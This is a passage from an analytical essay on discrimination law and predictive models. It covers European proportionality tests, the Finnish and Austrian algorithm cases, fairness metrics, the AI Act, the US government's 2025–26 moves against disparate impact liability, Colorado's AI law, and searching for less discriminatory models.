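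The result is close to *Manhart*, but the reasoning is narrower. The American court objected to judging a woman by the average for women, while the European court held legislators to a goal they had set themselves. Insurers can still base prices on the factors that sex stood in for, such as how far someone drives. If men then pay more on average, the dispute is about indirect discrimination, where accuracy matters much more.

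### The proportionality test

Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule or practice puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage and the defendant cannot justify it. European and British law have no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, and British courts have resisted fixed statistical thresholds. Claimants do not have to prove why their group does worse. Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of a shop manager who sets a minimum height so that all staff can reach the high shelves. Women are shorter on average, but the manager still has to justify the rule.

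A justification requires a legitimate aim, pursued by means that are appropriate and necessary. The wording in the British statute is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim", and courts apply much the same test.

A predictive model's aim is closely tied to its choice of target. British courts have accepted that lenders may protect the repayment of their loans, and an employer may obviously try to hire people who will do the job well. High accuracy doesn't show that an aim is legitimate, because a model can predict an illegitimate target perfectly. An employer whose model predicted a hiring panel's past choices would have to explain what real need it met by repeating those choices.

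Means are appropriate if they actually advance the aim. Accuracy is the employer's best evidence that they do, provided the labels measure what the employer says it is looking for. Sargeant and Magnusson propose comparing the probability of the recorded label with that of the true outcome. If the gap between the two differs between groups among people with the same legitimate features, they regard the label as unsuitable and possibly discriminatory. This difference is label bias, and here it is a flaw in the employer's justification.

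Whether a model is necessary depends on the alternatives. A slightly more accurate model may fail this test if another would serve the business nearly as well and exclude far fewer people. Sargeant and Magnusson point out that the alternative may be to give up automated decisions altogether. Courts also weigh the employer's need against the seriousness of the harm, so a useful model can still be disproportionate.

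In the first version of the A and B example, the employer would have to show why it needed the model that copies the raters. It could argue that this model agrees with the ratings more often than the alternative, and a court might accept that. But if the applicants cast real doubt on the ratings, that would also count against the employer at the necessity stage. If the raters were right, the employer should win in Europe too.

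### The Finnish credit case

In March 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled on a lender that had refused a man credit for online purchases. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* names the lender as Svea Ekonomi. The lender's scoring system used population statistics to work out how common bad credit records were in groups defined by sex, first language, age and place of residence, and gave applicants points accordingly. The lender did not ask about the man's income or financial situation.

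The man was a Finnish speaker between 31 and 40. According to Sargeant and Magnusson, he would have received the credit if he had been a woman, a native Swedish speaker, or at least 51. He also scored badly for living in a sparsely populated area, for which the lender had no statistically significant data.

The tribunal accepted that assessing creditworthiness was a legitimate aim. But it held that the law required lenders to assess the applicant's own credit behaviour, history, income and assets, not rely solely on a model built from other people's behaviour. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* reports that the tribunal found direct multiple discrimination and set a conditional fine of €100,000. Svea Ekonomi's country manager replied that no outside body should define a lender's criteria, and that the decision affected every company using statistical scoring.

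The manager had a point about the rest of the industry. Sargeant and Magnusson read the case largely as a failure to build an accurate model. With data on income, debts and employment, the lender could presumably have predicted repayment better and had less reason to use protected traits. But the tribunal's reasoning, as they report it, does not depend on how well the score predicted default. A model that uses income also judges one borrower by what the lender has learned from others. Taken literally, the tribunal's objection would cover that model too if the lender relied on nothing else, although income is at least a fact about the borrower's own finances.

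### The Austrian employment model

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, built a model called AMAS to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. It planned to make its advisers use the model from January 2021. In *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, listed the model's ten inputs: age group, sex, citizenship group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation, career history, the regional labour market and the length of the current case with the AMS.

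The model sorted people into three groups. Those with more than a 66% chance of at least 90 days' work in the next seven months went into the high group. Those with less than a 25% chance of 180 days' work in two years went into the low group, and everyone else into the middle. According to *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020), the AMS meant to spend most on the middle group because, in its experience, expensive programmes made little difference to the other two.

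The developers published an illustrative version of the model that subtracted 0.14 from a woman's score and counted care duties only against women. Non-EU citizens also lost points. The head of the AMS said that, according to the data, care duties had minimal effect on men's prospects. The AMS also argued that the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market.

A lower score could lead to more support or less. The published version was a logistic regression, so the 0.14 penalty is subtracted from the logarithm of the odds. If a man had a 66% chance, the threshold for the high group, a woman with otherwise identical data would have about 63% and would be placed in the middle group, where she would get more support. If the two-year model contained a similar penalty, a woman just above the 25% line would fall into the low group and lose support.

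Days in work are a real outcome that employers' discrimination can reduce. The "harsh reality" defence is therefore reasonable as an account of what the model predicted, but it does not justify how the AMS planned to use the predictions. The AMS could have used the same forecast to direct the most help to the people who face the most discrimination, but it planned to give less help to anyone it placed below the 25% line.

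The forecast may not have been very accurate, either. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on young jobseekers in Vienna and found that it misclassified about 30% of them. It also tended to wrongly put women in the high group, so some who needed support would have missed it. Removing the penalty for being a woman would probably have made that error more common. Most of the technical corrections the researchers tried reduced the disparities between men and women with only a modest loss of performance. Young people in one city may not be typical of Austria's jobseekers.

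Austrian courts spent five years on a case about AMAS under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, without deciding whether the system discriminated. In August 2020 the data protection authority ruled that the system would be banned from the start of 2021 unless the AMS found an adequate legal basis for it. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December, and the authority appealed.

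In December 2023 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that judgment aside. It agreed that existing law allowed the AMS to process the data for this purpose. But the EU Court of Justice had just ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that a score can itself be an automated decision if it largely determines what a human does next. The GDPR prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies. The lower court therefore had to find out how much the advisers would rely on the score.

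Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled for the public employment service (AMS) on 1 September 2025. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that advisers had to interview jobseekers before assessing their prospects, and could correct the model's values. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) noted that the data protection authority could still file an extraordinary appeal. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the AMS will not revive the project, having deleted its data and development work in 2020 and lost most of the roughly €2.5 million it had invested.

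A woman whom the penalty pushed into the low group might have had a good claim for direct sex discrimination, because the service would have given her less help than a man with the same record. After *Test-Achats*, the service could hardly have defended that difference by the accuracy of its statistics alone.

### Fairness measures that trust the labels

Developers often check a model for bias with a fairness measure, a statistic that compares its results across groups. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued that many of these measures fit EU law poorly. They call a measure "bias preserving" if a model that matched every label in its data would always pass. Equalised odds, for example, requires a model to have the same error rates for each group, both among people with positive labels and among people with negative ones.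 A model that matches every label can still fail a "bias transforming" measure, such as equal selection rates.

In the first version of the A and B example, the model that copies the raters makes no errors against the labels, so it satisfies equalised odds despite accepting far fewer people from B. The model that tracks true quality fails because it accepts 150 of the 650 people in B with negative labels, an apparent error rate of 23%, compared with zero in A. A developer using equalised odds would reject the better model as unfair to A.

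Wachter and colleagues argued that EU law aims at substantive equality, meaning that it tries to improve the position of disadvantaged groups as well as to stop new discrimination. A developer who uses a bias-preserving measure treats the labels as a neutral baseline and so accepts whatever inequality produced them. They argued that a model chosen this way can create a disadvantage that its user must justify. They recommended bias-transforming measures instead, but did not conclude that bias-preserving measures are always unlawful.

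The obvious difficulty is the second version of the example, in which the raters were right and equal selection rates would mean accepting people from B who cannot do the job. Sargeant and Magnusson offer a measure meant to handle both versions, which they call conditional estimation parity. They define a model's estimation error as

estimated probability − true probability

and require the average error to be the same for each group among people with the same legitimate features. In the first version, the model that copies the raters underestimates good applicants from B by 30 percentage points on average and makes no error about good applicants from A, so it fails. In the second version its estimates are correct and it passes, despite the impact ratio of 0.70. These are sensible answers. Unfortunately, nobody can calculate the measure without knowing applicants' true chances, and Sargeant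 and Magnusson acknowledge that the true model is never known in practice.

The two accounts disagree mainly about differences that are real but have unjust causes, as in the Austrian case. Sargeant and Magnusson think a statistical disparity carries little legal weight until a court has allowed for true and legitimate differences. That is hard to reconcile with their own example of the height rule, where a true difference is why the manager has to justify the rule. Wachter and colleagues seem right about how a case begins, but an accurate model of a legitimate target should usually be upheld if no less harmful alternative exists, so Sargeant and Magnusson are more convincing about how it would often end. An employer that equalised selection rates by scoring people differently according to race would also risk a claim of direct discrimination, and in Britain good motives would not excuse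 it.

### Data rules in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates training data. It classes as high-risk most systems that screen job applicants, score individuals' creditworthiness or decide university admissions. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to state their assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure. They must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

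A developer that trains a model on supervisors' ratings would therefore have to write down its assumption that the ratings measure performance. That document could be very useful to a claimant who managed to obtain it. But the Act sets no threshold for unacceptable bias and, like the American Uniform Guidelines, offers no test for telling a biased label from a real difference.

Developers can hardly check for ethnic bias without data on people's ethnicity. The GDPR normally forbids them to process this and other special categories of data, such as religion, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act allows it when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Developers must then restrict access to the data, keep it from third parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Sex and age are not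 special categories, so the ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

Amendments in 2026 postponed the Article 10 duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They also extended the exception for sensitive data to organisations that use AI systems and to systems outside the high-risk class, but the exception still applies only where using the data is strictly necessary. Britain has no equivalent of the Act, but Sargeant and Magnusson note that British data protection law may allow organisations to use personal characteristics where they need them to review whether groups are treated equally.

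## The case for letting accuracy prevail

In Europe, an employer with an accurate model may still have to show that it had no less harmful way to meet its needs. In the United States, by contrast, the Trump administration has been trying since April 2025 to end disparate impact liability wherever it can. Its officials argue that a business treats people fairly if it ignores their race and sex and chooses them by merit or risk, even when some groups get fewer jobs or loans. If they are right, an accurate model that leaves out protected traits needs no correction.

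The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gave the fullest official statement of this position in its June 2026 opinion on Title VII. The opinion draws repeatedly on Gail Heriot, a law professor who argued in 2020 that disparate impact liability makes almost everything an employer does presumptively illegal.

### The argument

The office started from the premise that the Constitution and Title VII guarantee equal treatment, not equal outcomes. A model that has no information about race gives the same score to any two applicants with the same record. If it accepts one group more often, the argument goes, the groups' records must differ. To close the gap, an employer would have to reject someone it would otherwise have accepted, and that person did nothing to cause the gap. Justice Stevens showed a similar concern for the individual in *Manhart*.

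The office objected mainly to the incentives that liability for disparities creates. Almost any job requirement excludes more of one protected group than another, so an employer has to think about race whenever it sets one. It also has to count its applicants by race to find out whether it has a disparity. The easiest way to avoid a lawsuit may then be to select applicants of each race at the same rate. The office's example was New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates had done better.

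That is plausible, and four justices had the same worry in *Watson*. But the office didn't estimate how many employers behave this way. An employer that fears a lawsuit can also protect itself by checking whether its test predicts performance, which doesn't require treating anyone differently by race. The office answered that checking costs too much. It counted 34 items that the Uniform Guidelines treat as essential just for documenting a criterion-related study. A small firm might well drop a useful test rather than validate it, and would then presumably fall back on unvalidated interviews and hunches.

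In a December 2025 order against state AI laws, President Trump also warned that a Colorado act might force AI models to "produce false results" to avoid a disparity (quoted in Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*, 2026). Brett Shumate, who heads the Justice Department's Civil Division, used the same words in an April press release (Justice Department, 2026).

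The charge makes sense if the model was right. Suppose a lender's model correctly gives an applicant a 30% chance of default, and a developer changes the figure to 20% so that approval rates match. The new figure is wrong, and so is any interest rate the lender calculates from it. But the lender could instead leave the estimate at 30% and approve the loan anyway. It would take on more risk and might treat applicants unequally, but it would not be stating anything false.

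Mistakes in an applicant's favour can also hurt people. In the second version of the A and B example, the raters were right, and 500 applicants from A and 350 from B would do the job well. An employer with 850 places could fill every one with a good worker. If it took 425 people from each group instead, it would hire 75 from B who cannot do the job and turn away 75 from A who can. Some of the harm would fall on colleagues and customers.

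A borrower who defaults may lose a car or a home, and other borrowers help pay for the lender's loss. If a lender loses 60% of every one-year loan that defaults, and 5% of its loans default, it has to charge the customers who repay about 3.2% of what they borrow to cover its losses. If the default rate rises to 8%, the charge rises to about 5.2%.

The administration does accept less accurate models, though, when the alternative is to judge people by race or sex. Sex improves forecasts of lifespan, and it improved the Austrian employment service's forecast of who would find work, but nobody in the administration has proposed that employers use race or sex wherever they improve a prediction. But its officials reject giving up accuracy to make results more equal. They therefore need a reason to give up some accuracy for equal treatment but none for equal results, and the constitutional argument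 is meant to supply it.

### Proof that a model predicts risk

During the first Trump administration, officials tried to write the argument into a rule about models. In August 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Fair Housing Act, proposed a special defence for lenders, insurers and landlords whose models had a disparate impact. A defendant could have used it in any of three ways:

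- It could disclose the model's main inputs, show that none of them was a close substitute for a protected trait, and show that the model predicted credit risk or met a similar valid objective.
- It could show that a recognised third party that sets industry standards had produced the model, and that it was using the model as intended.
- It could show that a neutral expert had validated the model as a statistically sound and accurate predictor whose inputs were not close substitutes for protected traits.

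Accuracy would have been close to a complete defence under the first and last of these. A credit model trained on repayment records could probably have qualified. The option for industry-standard models was much harder to justify, because a lender could have relied on it without showing that the model worked for its own applicants or that anyone had examined the model's effects.

In its final rule of September 2020, HUD replaced this version with a different defence for predictive models. HUD reasoned that if a lender holds one group to an unnecessarily strict standard, the members of that group who get loans should default less often than other borrowers. If they default as often or more, the model was not too strict with them.

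This test is clever because it uses real outcomes, but it can give the wrong answer. Suppose a lender accepts applicants from group A with up to a 10% risk of default, but applicants from group B only up to 8%. If most approved borrowers in A have a risk of around 2% and most in B around 7%, the borrowers from B will default more often. The lender would pass the test even though it turned away people in B who were safer than some it accepted from A.

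The 2020 rule never took effect. According to HUD (2026), a federal court in Massachusetts blocked it that October, and the department went back to its original 2013 rule in 2023. In the same notice, HUD proposed to repeal the 2013 rule as well.

The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion requires far less of a defendant than HUD did in 2019, since a practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" to the business. The office also listed requirements it presumes are job related, including aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school graduation, although Duke Power lost its case over a diploma requirement and general aptitude tests.

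The office read *Griggs* as a case about hidden intent. Duke Power had segregated its jobs, and it introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect, so there was at least a serious risk that it meant to discriminate. On this reading, disparate impact law exists to catch deliberate discrimination that plaintiffs cannot prove directly. The history supports the suspicion about Duke Power, but Burger accepted the lower courts' finding that the company had no intent to discriminate and still ruled against it.

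The argument for accuracy is therefore better than the legal standard the office drew from it. When the Justice Department announced the opinion, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that businesses could now "hire based on performance". But they could also hire using a model that nobody had checked against job performance, as long as the model looked reasonable. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), a reply to the administration's campaign, former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows writes that the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires, which anyone who cares about accuracy should also want to know.

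### How far the argument depends on the label

The arguments so far for accuracy all assume that the model is right about merit or risk. That assumption is safer for some labels than for others.

The case for accuracy is strongest when the model predicts a real outcome such as default, because a model that predicts well gives the lender true information. Redlining may explain why one group has less savings to fall back on, but a loan that the borrower cannot repay does not undo that history and may make the borrower's position worse. Even here, the model may be less accurate for the kinds of people the lender used to reject, because the lender has repayment records only for people it approved (the "selective labels" problem). A defender of the model has to show or assume that this does not matter much.

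When a model predicts a flawed measure, such as a supervisor's rating, the argument for accuracy can favor correcting the model. In the first version of the A and B example, 150 good applicants from B had bad ratings, and the model that reproduced the ratings rejected them. A developer who corrected the model would replace false results with true ones. Leaving it uncorrected would harm both those applicants and the employer that missed out on hiring them. Even if the model's measured accuracy were high, its defender would need independent evidence that the ratings are sound.

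The argument is weakest when a model is trained to predict past decisions. The St George's program would probably still have predicted the panel's gradings rather well without data on sex, surnames and birthplaces. But correctly predicting that the panel would have rejected an applicant doesn't show whether she would make a good doctor. Experienced assessors surely know something about merit, so their gradings could count as a flawed measure of it, but the school would need evidence of how flawed they were.

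The Office of Legal Counsel's standard would protect all three kinds of model without distinguishing between them. Doubt about a label now hurts the employer at the business necessity step, but the office would presume in the employer's favour. It also wrote that a plaintiff who proposes an alternative cannot win if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. Whether biased ratings understate a group's performance is nearly always debatable. An employer would therefore win both versions of the A and B example, including the one in which its model rejects 150 good workers by mistake.

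Under the opinion, an employer can still be liable if it refuses an equally effective alternative with less disparity. But the office considers a race-neutral change to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If an employer looks for such an alternative before anyone sues, its search could be used as evidence against it.

### Federal action in 2025 and 2026

The campaign began on April 23, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". As HUD quotes it, the order made it national policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It required every agency to review its disparate impact rules and consider changing or repealing them.

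The Justice Department rescinded the disparate-impact rules in its Title VI regulations in December 2025. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, the department reasoned that Title VI gives no agency the power to forbid unintentional effects. The Transportation Department rescinded its equivalent rules in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department did the same in July.

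In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published its final rule on April 22, 2026, and the rule has been in force since July 21. The bureau adopted it as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments were opposed. The rule removes the effects test from Regulation B and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise one. The law firm Husch Blackwell summarises the reasoning in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The Supreme Court had allowed disparate impact claims over housing and age discrimination because those statutes contain phrases about effects, such as "otherwise adversely affect". The credit act bans discrimination "on the basis of" a protected trait, which the bureau reads as referring to the lender's intent.

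A lender still may not deliberately use a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race. Under the rule, for-profit lenders also can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special purpose credit programs, which lenders set up for groups that have trouble getting loans. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that in August the Federal Trade Commission, which also polices some lenders, stopped enforcing disparate impact claims.

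HUD's repeal is further behind. In January 2026 the department proposed deleting its disparate impact rule and leaving the subject to the courts. It pointed out that since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so its rule carried little weight. The comment period closed on February 13, and HUD does not appear to have issued a final repeal. HUD says the repeal would not change anyone's rights or obligations, because the Supreme Court's ruling in *Inclusive Communities* would stand.

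The EEOC has done the most. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, had asked for the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, and the agency rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action within three weeks of receiving the opinion. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can no longer defend themselves against discrimination claims by showing they relied on those guidelines in good faith. In October the agency also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026).

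In July the commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending the workforce reports that large employers have filed since 1966. Companies with at least 100 employees must report how many workers they have in each of ten broad job categories, by sex and race. According to Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, the agency called the data unnecessary for enforcement and thought that collecting it might encourage discrimination. The reports are crude because, like the student numbers at St George's, they do not show who applied, but they give the agency and the public some idea of where to look for discrimination.

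For predictive models, the most important change would be the withdrawal of the Uniform Guidelines and their validation standards. The EEOC sent its proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency had been aiming to finish in November 2026. The law firm Seyfarth noted in July that existing requirements remain in effect until the agency takes further action. The federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the guidelines from its regulations.

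On June 24, fifteen days after the Office of Legal Counsel called the guidelines unconstitutional, a White House office renewed approval for the records that employers must keep under them. DirectEmployers (2026), an association of employers, reported that the approval lasts until June 2029.

### Colorado

The administration also targeted state law. Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, was the first comprehensive state law on discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring, lending and admissions. It would have required companies that built or used such systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", and those that used them to run risk management programs and assess their systems' effects every year. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations, and legislators later postponed its effective date from February to June 30, 2026.

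On April 9, 2026, the AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to stop the act. It argued that Colorado would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to change Grok's output to fit the state's views on fairness. It also claimed that the act was too vague, burdened commerce in other states, and violated equal protection by exempting the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

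The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later and made only an equal protection argument. According to Barnes & Thornburg, the department claimed that the act created liability from "statistics alone", which would force companies to adjust their models by race and sex. Where places are limited, as in hiring or admissions, such adjustments would take places from other applicants. The department also objected that the exemption allowed discrimination.

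The claim about "statistics alone" is doubtful. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, and a disparity that a business can justify is usually lawful. A lender with an accurate and necessary model could have argued that it had nothing to correct. But the act required companies to guard against foreseeable risks before any court had ruled on their justification, so a cautious developer might well have evened out outcomes across groups to be safe, as the department feared.

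No court ruled on the argument before the state replaced the act. On April 27 a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado's attorney general to postpone enforcement, and on May 14 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) describes it as a law about notice and disclosure. The new law drops the risk programs, the annual assessments and the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A company will have to tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days, and they can then ask for a human review and correct mistakes in their data.

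The right to correct data will not help much with biased labels. According to *Colorado's AI Reset* (Priebe and Riley, 2026), the right covers factual errors but excludes opinions, predictions and scores. A worker could presumably fix a wrong employment date but not an unfair performance rating. Only the attorney general can enforce the new act, and companies get 60 days to correct a violation.

Priebe and Riley attribute the change more to business lobbying and a working group that Polis had set up than to federal pressure, and think the lawsuit mainly made legislators hurry. The senator who sponsored the 2024 act also sponsored its replacement. The privacy group EPIC noted in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the rewrite might leave xAI with nothing to sue over, although McDermott expected both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new act too. Colorado's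 older discrimination laws still apply to decisions made with AI.

### What remains of disparate impact law

The administration's critics reply that Congress has not changed Title VII. According to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, an alert from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion binds only the EEOC. The statute still requires an employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job related, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption that most tests are. The office also cited *Wards Cove* for the rule that an alternative must be equally effective, taking cost into account, but it is doubtful that the rule survived the 1991 act.

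Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former EEOC leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers. Their concern is understandable, since an employer that stopped validating its model because of the opinion could face a private lawsuit a few years later with no evidence that the model works.

On May 27, 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the CFPB's rule. In their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), they argue that the bureau relied on speculation, allowed only 32 days for comments and ignored the purpose of the credit act. They also warn that without disparate impact liability, lenders' models can "bake in" past discrimination. Two of the plaintiffs are consultancies that help lenders test models for disparities, and they say they have already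 lost work because of the rule. That gives them standing to sue, but also a commercial interest in the outcome.

The plaintiffs argue that "on the basis of" in the credit act can refer to effects, because the Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Griggs*. This is not very convincing, since the phrase comes from Burger's opinion and not from Title VII. Their argument from history is better. A Senate report on the 1976 version of the act cited *Griggs*, the Federal Reserve adopted the effects test the next year, and Congress then left the test alone for decades. Bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination both failed. The bureau answers that the text is clear enough to make the history irrelevant.

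One of the country's oldest civil rights groups has since filed another suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. *Loper Bright* may help the challengers because it means that judges do not have to accept the CFPB's new reading of the credit act, although HUD used the same decision to explain why its own rule was not worth keeping. The courts have not settled whether the act allows disparate impact claims. Husch Blackwell found that the Sixth Circuit had assumed it does, while the D.C. Circuit had declined to decide.

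Private plaintiffs are therefore in quite different positions depending on the field:

| Field | Position of federal agencies | Private disparate impact suits |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The EEOC is moving to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines | Available under Title VII |
| Consumer credit | The CFPB rejects disparate impact liability, and the FTC has stopped enforcing it | Possible, but the courts have not settled the question |
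| Housing and mortgages | HUD has proposed to repeal its rule | Available under the Fair Housing Act |
| University admissions | The Justice and Education Departments have rescinded their rules | Not available under Title VI since *Sandoval* |

State law fills some of the gaps. California, New York and Massachusetts are among the states whose statutes allow claims based on a lending practice's effects, according to Husch Blackwell, which advised lenders to keep monitoring their models for disparities. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance stating that civil rights protections remain enforceable and that they will keep enforcing them. The guidance covers housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026).

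These attorneys general may matter more than the right to sue privately. A rejected applicant sees one decision and cannot tell how often the model rejects people like her. Collier could test the St George's program only because he worked there. A federal agency could have demanded the records, and a state attorney general usually still can. A lender that uses one model nationwide would then have to defend it in the states that enforce their own rules, regardless of the CFPB's position.

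## The case for choosing an equally accurate model with less disparity

A lender would find it much easier to defend its model to a state attorney general if it had already looked for one that predicts repayment just as well but approves different groups at closer rates. Many researchers think it would usually find one. If they are right, firms can often reduce a disparity without giving up accuracy.

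### Why equally accurate models differ

Developers can almost always build many models with about the same accuracy that use different inputs, weigh them differently and make mistakes about different people. This is called model multiplicity, and the statistician Leo Breiman described a version of it in 2001 as the "Rashomon effect". In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that much of the debate wrongly assumes that every prediction problem has a single best model. If that were true, any change that reduced disparity would also reduce accuracy.

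Accuracy measures how many mistakes a model makes, regardless of whom they affect. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 350 of 1,000 in group B have positive labels, as in the earlier example, and that an employer's model classifies 80% of each group correctly. In each group, it rejects 100 people with positive labels and accepts 100 with negative ones. It therefore accepts 500 people from A and 350 from B, an impact ratio of 0.70. Another model might treat A the same way but reject only 25 people with positive labels in B and accept 175 with negative ones. It still makes 200 mistakes in B, so its accuracy is also 80%, but it accepts 500 people from each group.

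A perfect model makes no mistakes, so changing any of its decisions to accept equal shares of groups A and B would make it less accurate. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) worked out which combinations of accuracy and disparity are mathematically possible, given each group's size and base rate. They found that a model with less disparity exists in most reasonable settings.

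Equally accurate models are not always equally valuable to the firm, though. In the example, 71% of the people the original model accepts from B have positive labels, compared with 65% for the alternative. A lender usually loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan, so it could fairly object to switching. It should probably set its standard by the cost of each kind of mistake, not just the number of mistakes.

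### The duty to search

Black and colleagues conclude that when a model has a disparate impact, a less discriminatory one almost always exists. Developers seldom find it by accident, because they make a long series of choices about data, inputs and model types, and each choice rules out models they never test for disparity.

Black and colleagues would therefore give employers, lenders and landlords a legal duty to search reasonably for a model with less disparity before they use one with a disparate impact. As part of its business necessity defence, a defendant would have to show that it had searched, and new rules on AI would require a search during development. No court had considered such a duty when they wrote. The duty would move part of the plaintiff's burden at the third step of a disparate impact case to the defendant at the second, which would bring American law closer to European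 law.

The practical case for giving firms this duty is strong, because a firm that builds a model already trains and compares many candidate models, and it has the data and staff that a rejected applicant lacks. But the claim that an alternative "almost always" exists covers even trivial improvements, such as a model that narrows a 15-point gap by a tenth of a point. The size of the reduction firms can expect and the effort needed to find it matter more. The duty also assumes that a firm may legally choose a model partly for its racial effects, which the Justice Department disputes.

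### How a search works

A simple search has five steps:

1. The firm sets aside some of its records as held-out data, which it does not use for training.
2. It trains many models on the rest, varying the random starting point, the sample of records, the inputs or the type of model.
3. It measures each model's accuracy on the held-out data and discards any below a floor that it fixed in advance.
4. It compares the impact ratios of the remaining models and chooses the highest.
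5. It checks the chosen model on a second held-out set that played no part in the choice.

An employer that trained five models might get these results:

| Model | Measured accuracy | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.0% | 50% | 35% | 0.70 |
| Second | 81.5% | 52% | 34% | 0.65 |
| Third | 80.5% | 48% | 38% | 0.79 |
| Fourth | 80.0% | 46% | 39% | 0.85 |
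| Fifth | 76.0% | 45% | 43% | 0.96 |

With a floor of 80%, the employer would discard the fifth model and choose the fourth. It would give up one point of accuracy and pass the four-fifths rule. An employer that cared only about accuracy would have chosen the second model, which has the lowest impact ratio.

Without the last check, a firm can easily mistake luck for improvement. Suppose the employer trains 100 models, each of which would accept 50% of A and 35% of B over long use. It tests each model on a different random sample of 200 applicants from each group. The measured gap has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so some models will appear to have a gap of 10 points and others 20. The smallest of the 100 gaps will be around 3 points. The employer might see acceptance rates of 44% and 41%, an impact ratio of 0.93, and believe it had solved the problem. Over long use, the model's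 ratio would still be 0.70.

If the employer tests every model on the same applicants, some of the chance error is common to all the models, so the best model's result is less exaggerated. Larger samples reduce the exaggeration more. With 20,000 applicants from each group, the best of the 100 models would look only a little over 1 point better than it really is. A firm could also deliberately exploit this kind of chance error by reporting whichever result looked best. Laufer and colleagues mention that other researchers call this "D-hacking".

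### When a firm may stop

Critics of the duty complain that the search has no natural end, since the next model could always be better. One objection, on a financial services blog, was that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) tried to supply a limit in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. They assume that the firm can say what it costs to train one more model and what a one-point reduction in disparity is worth to it. Under their rule, the firm should stop when the expected benefit of another model is less than its cost.

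The firm doesn't know that expected benefit, but Hays and colleagues derived an upper limit for it:

limit = u × p, where p = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

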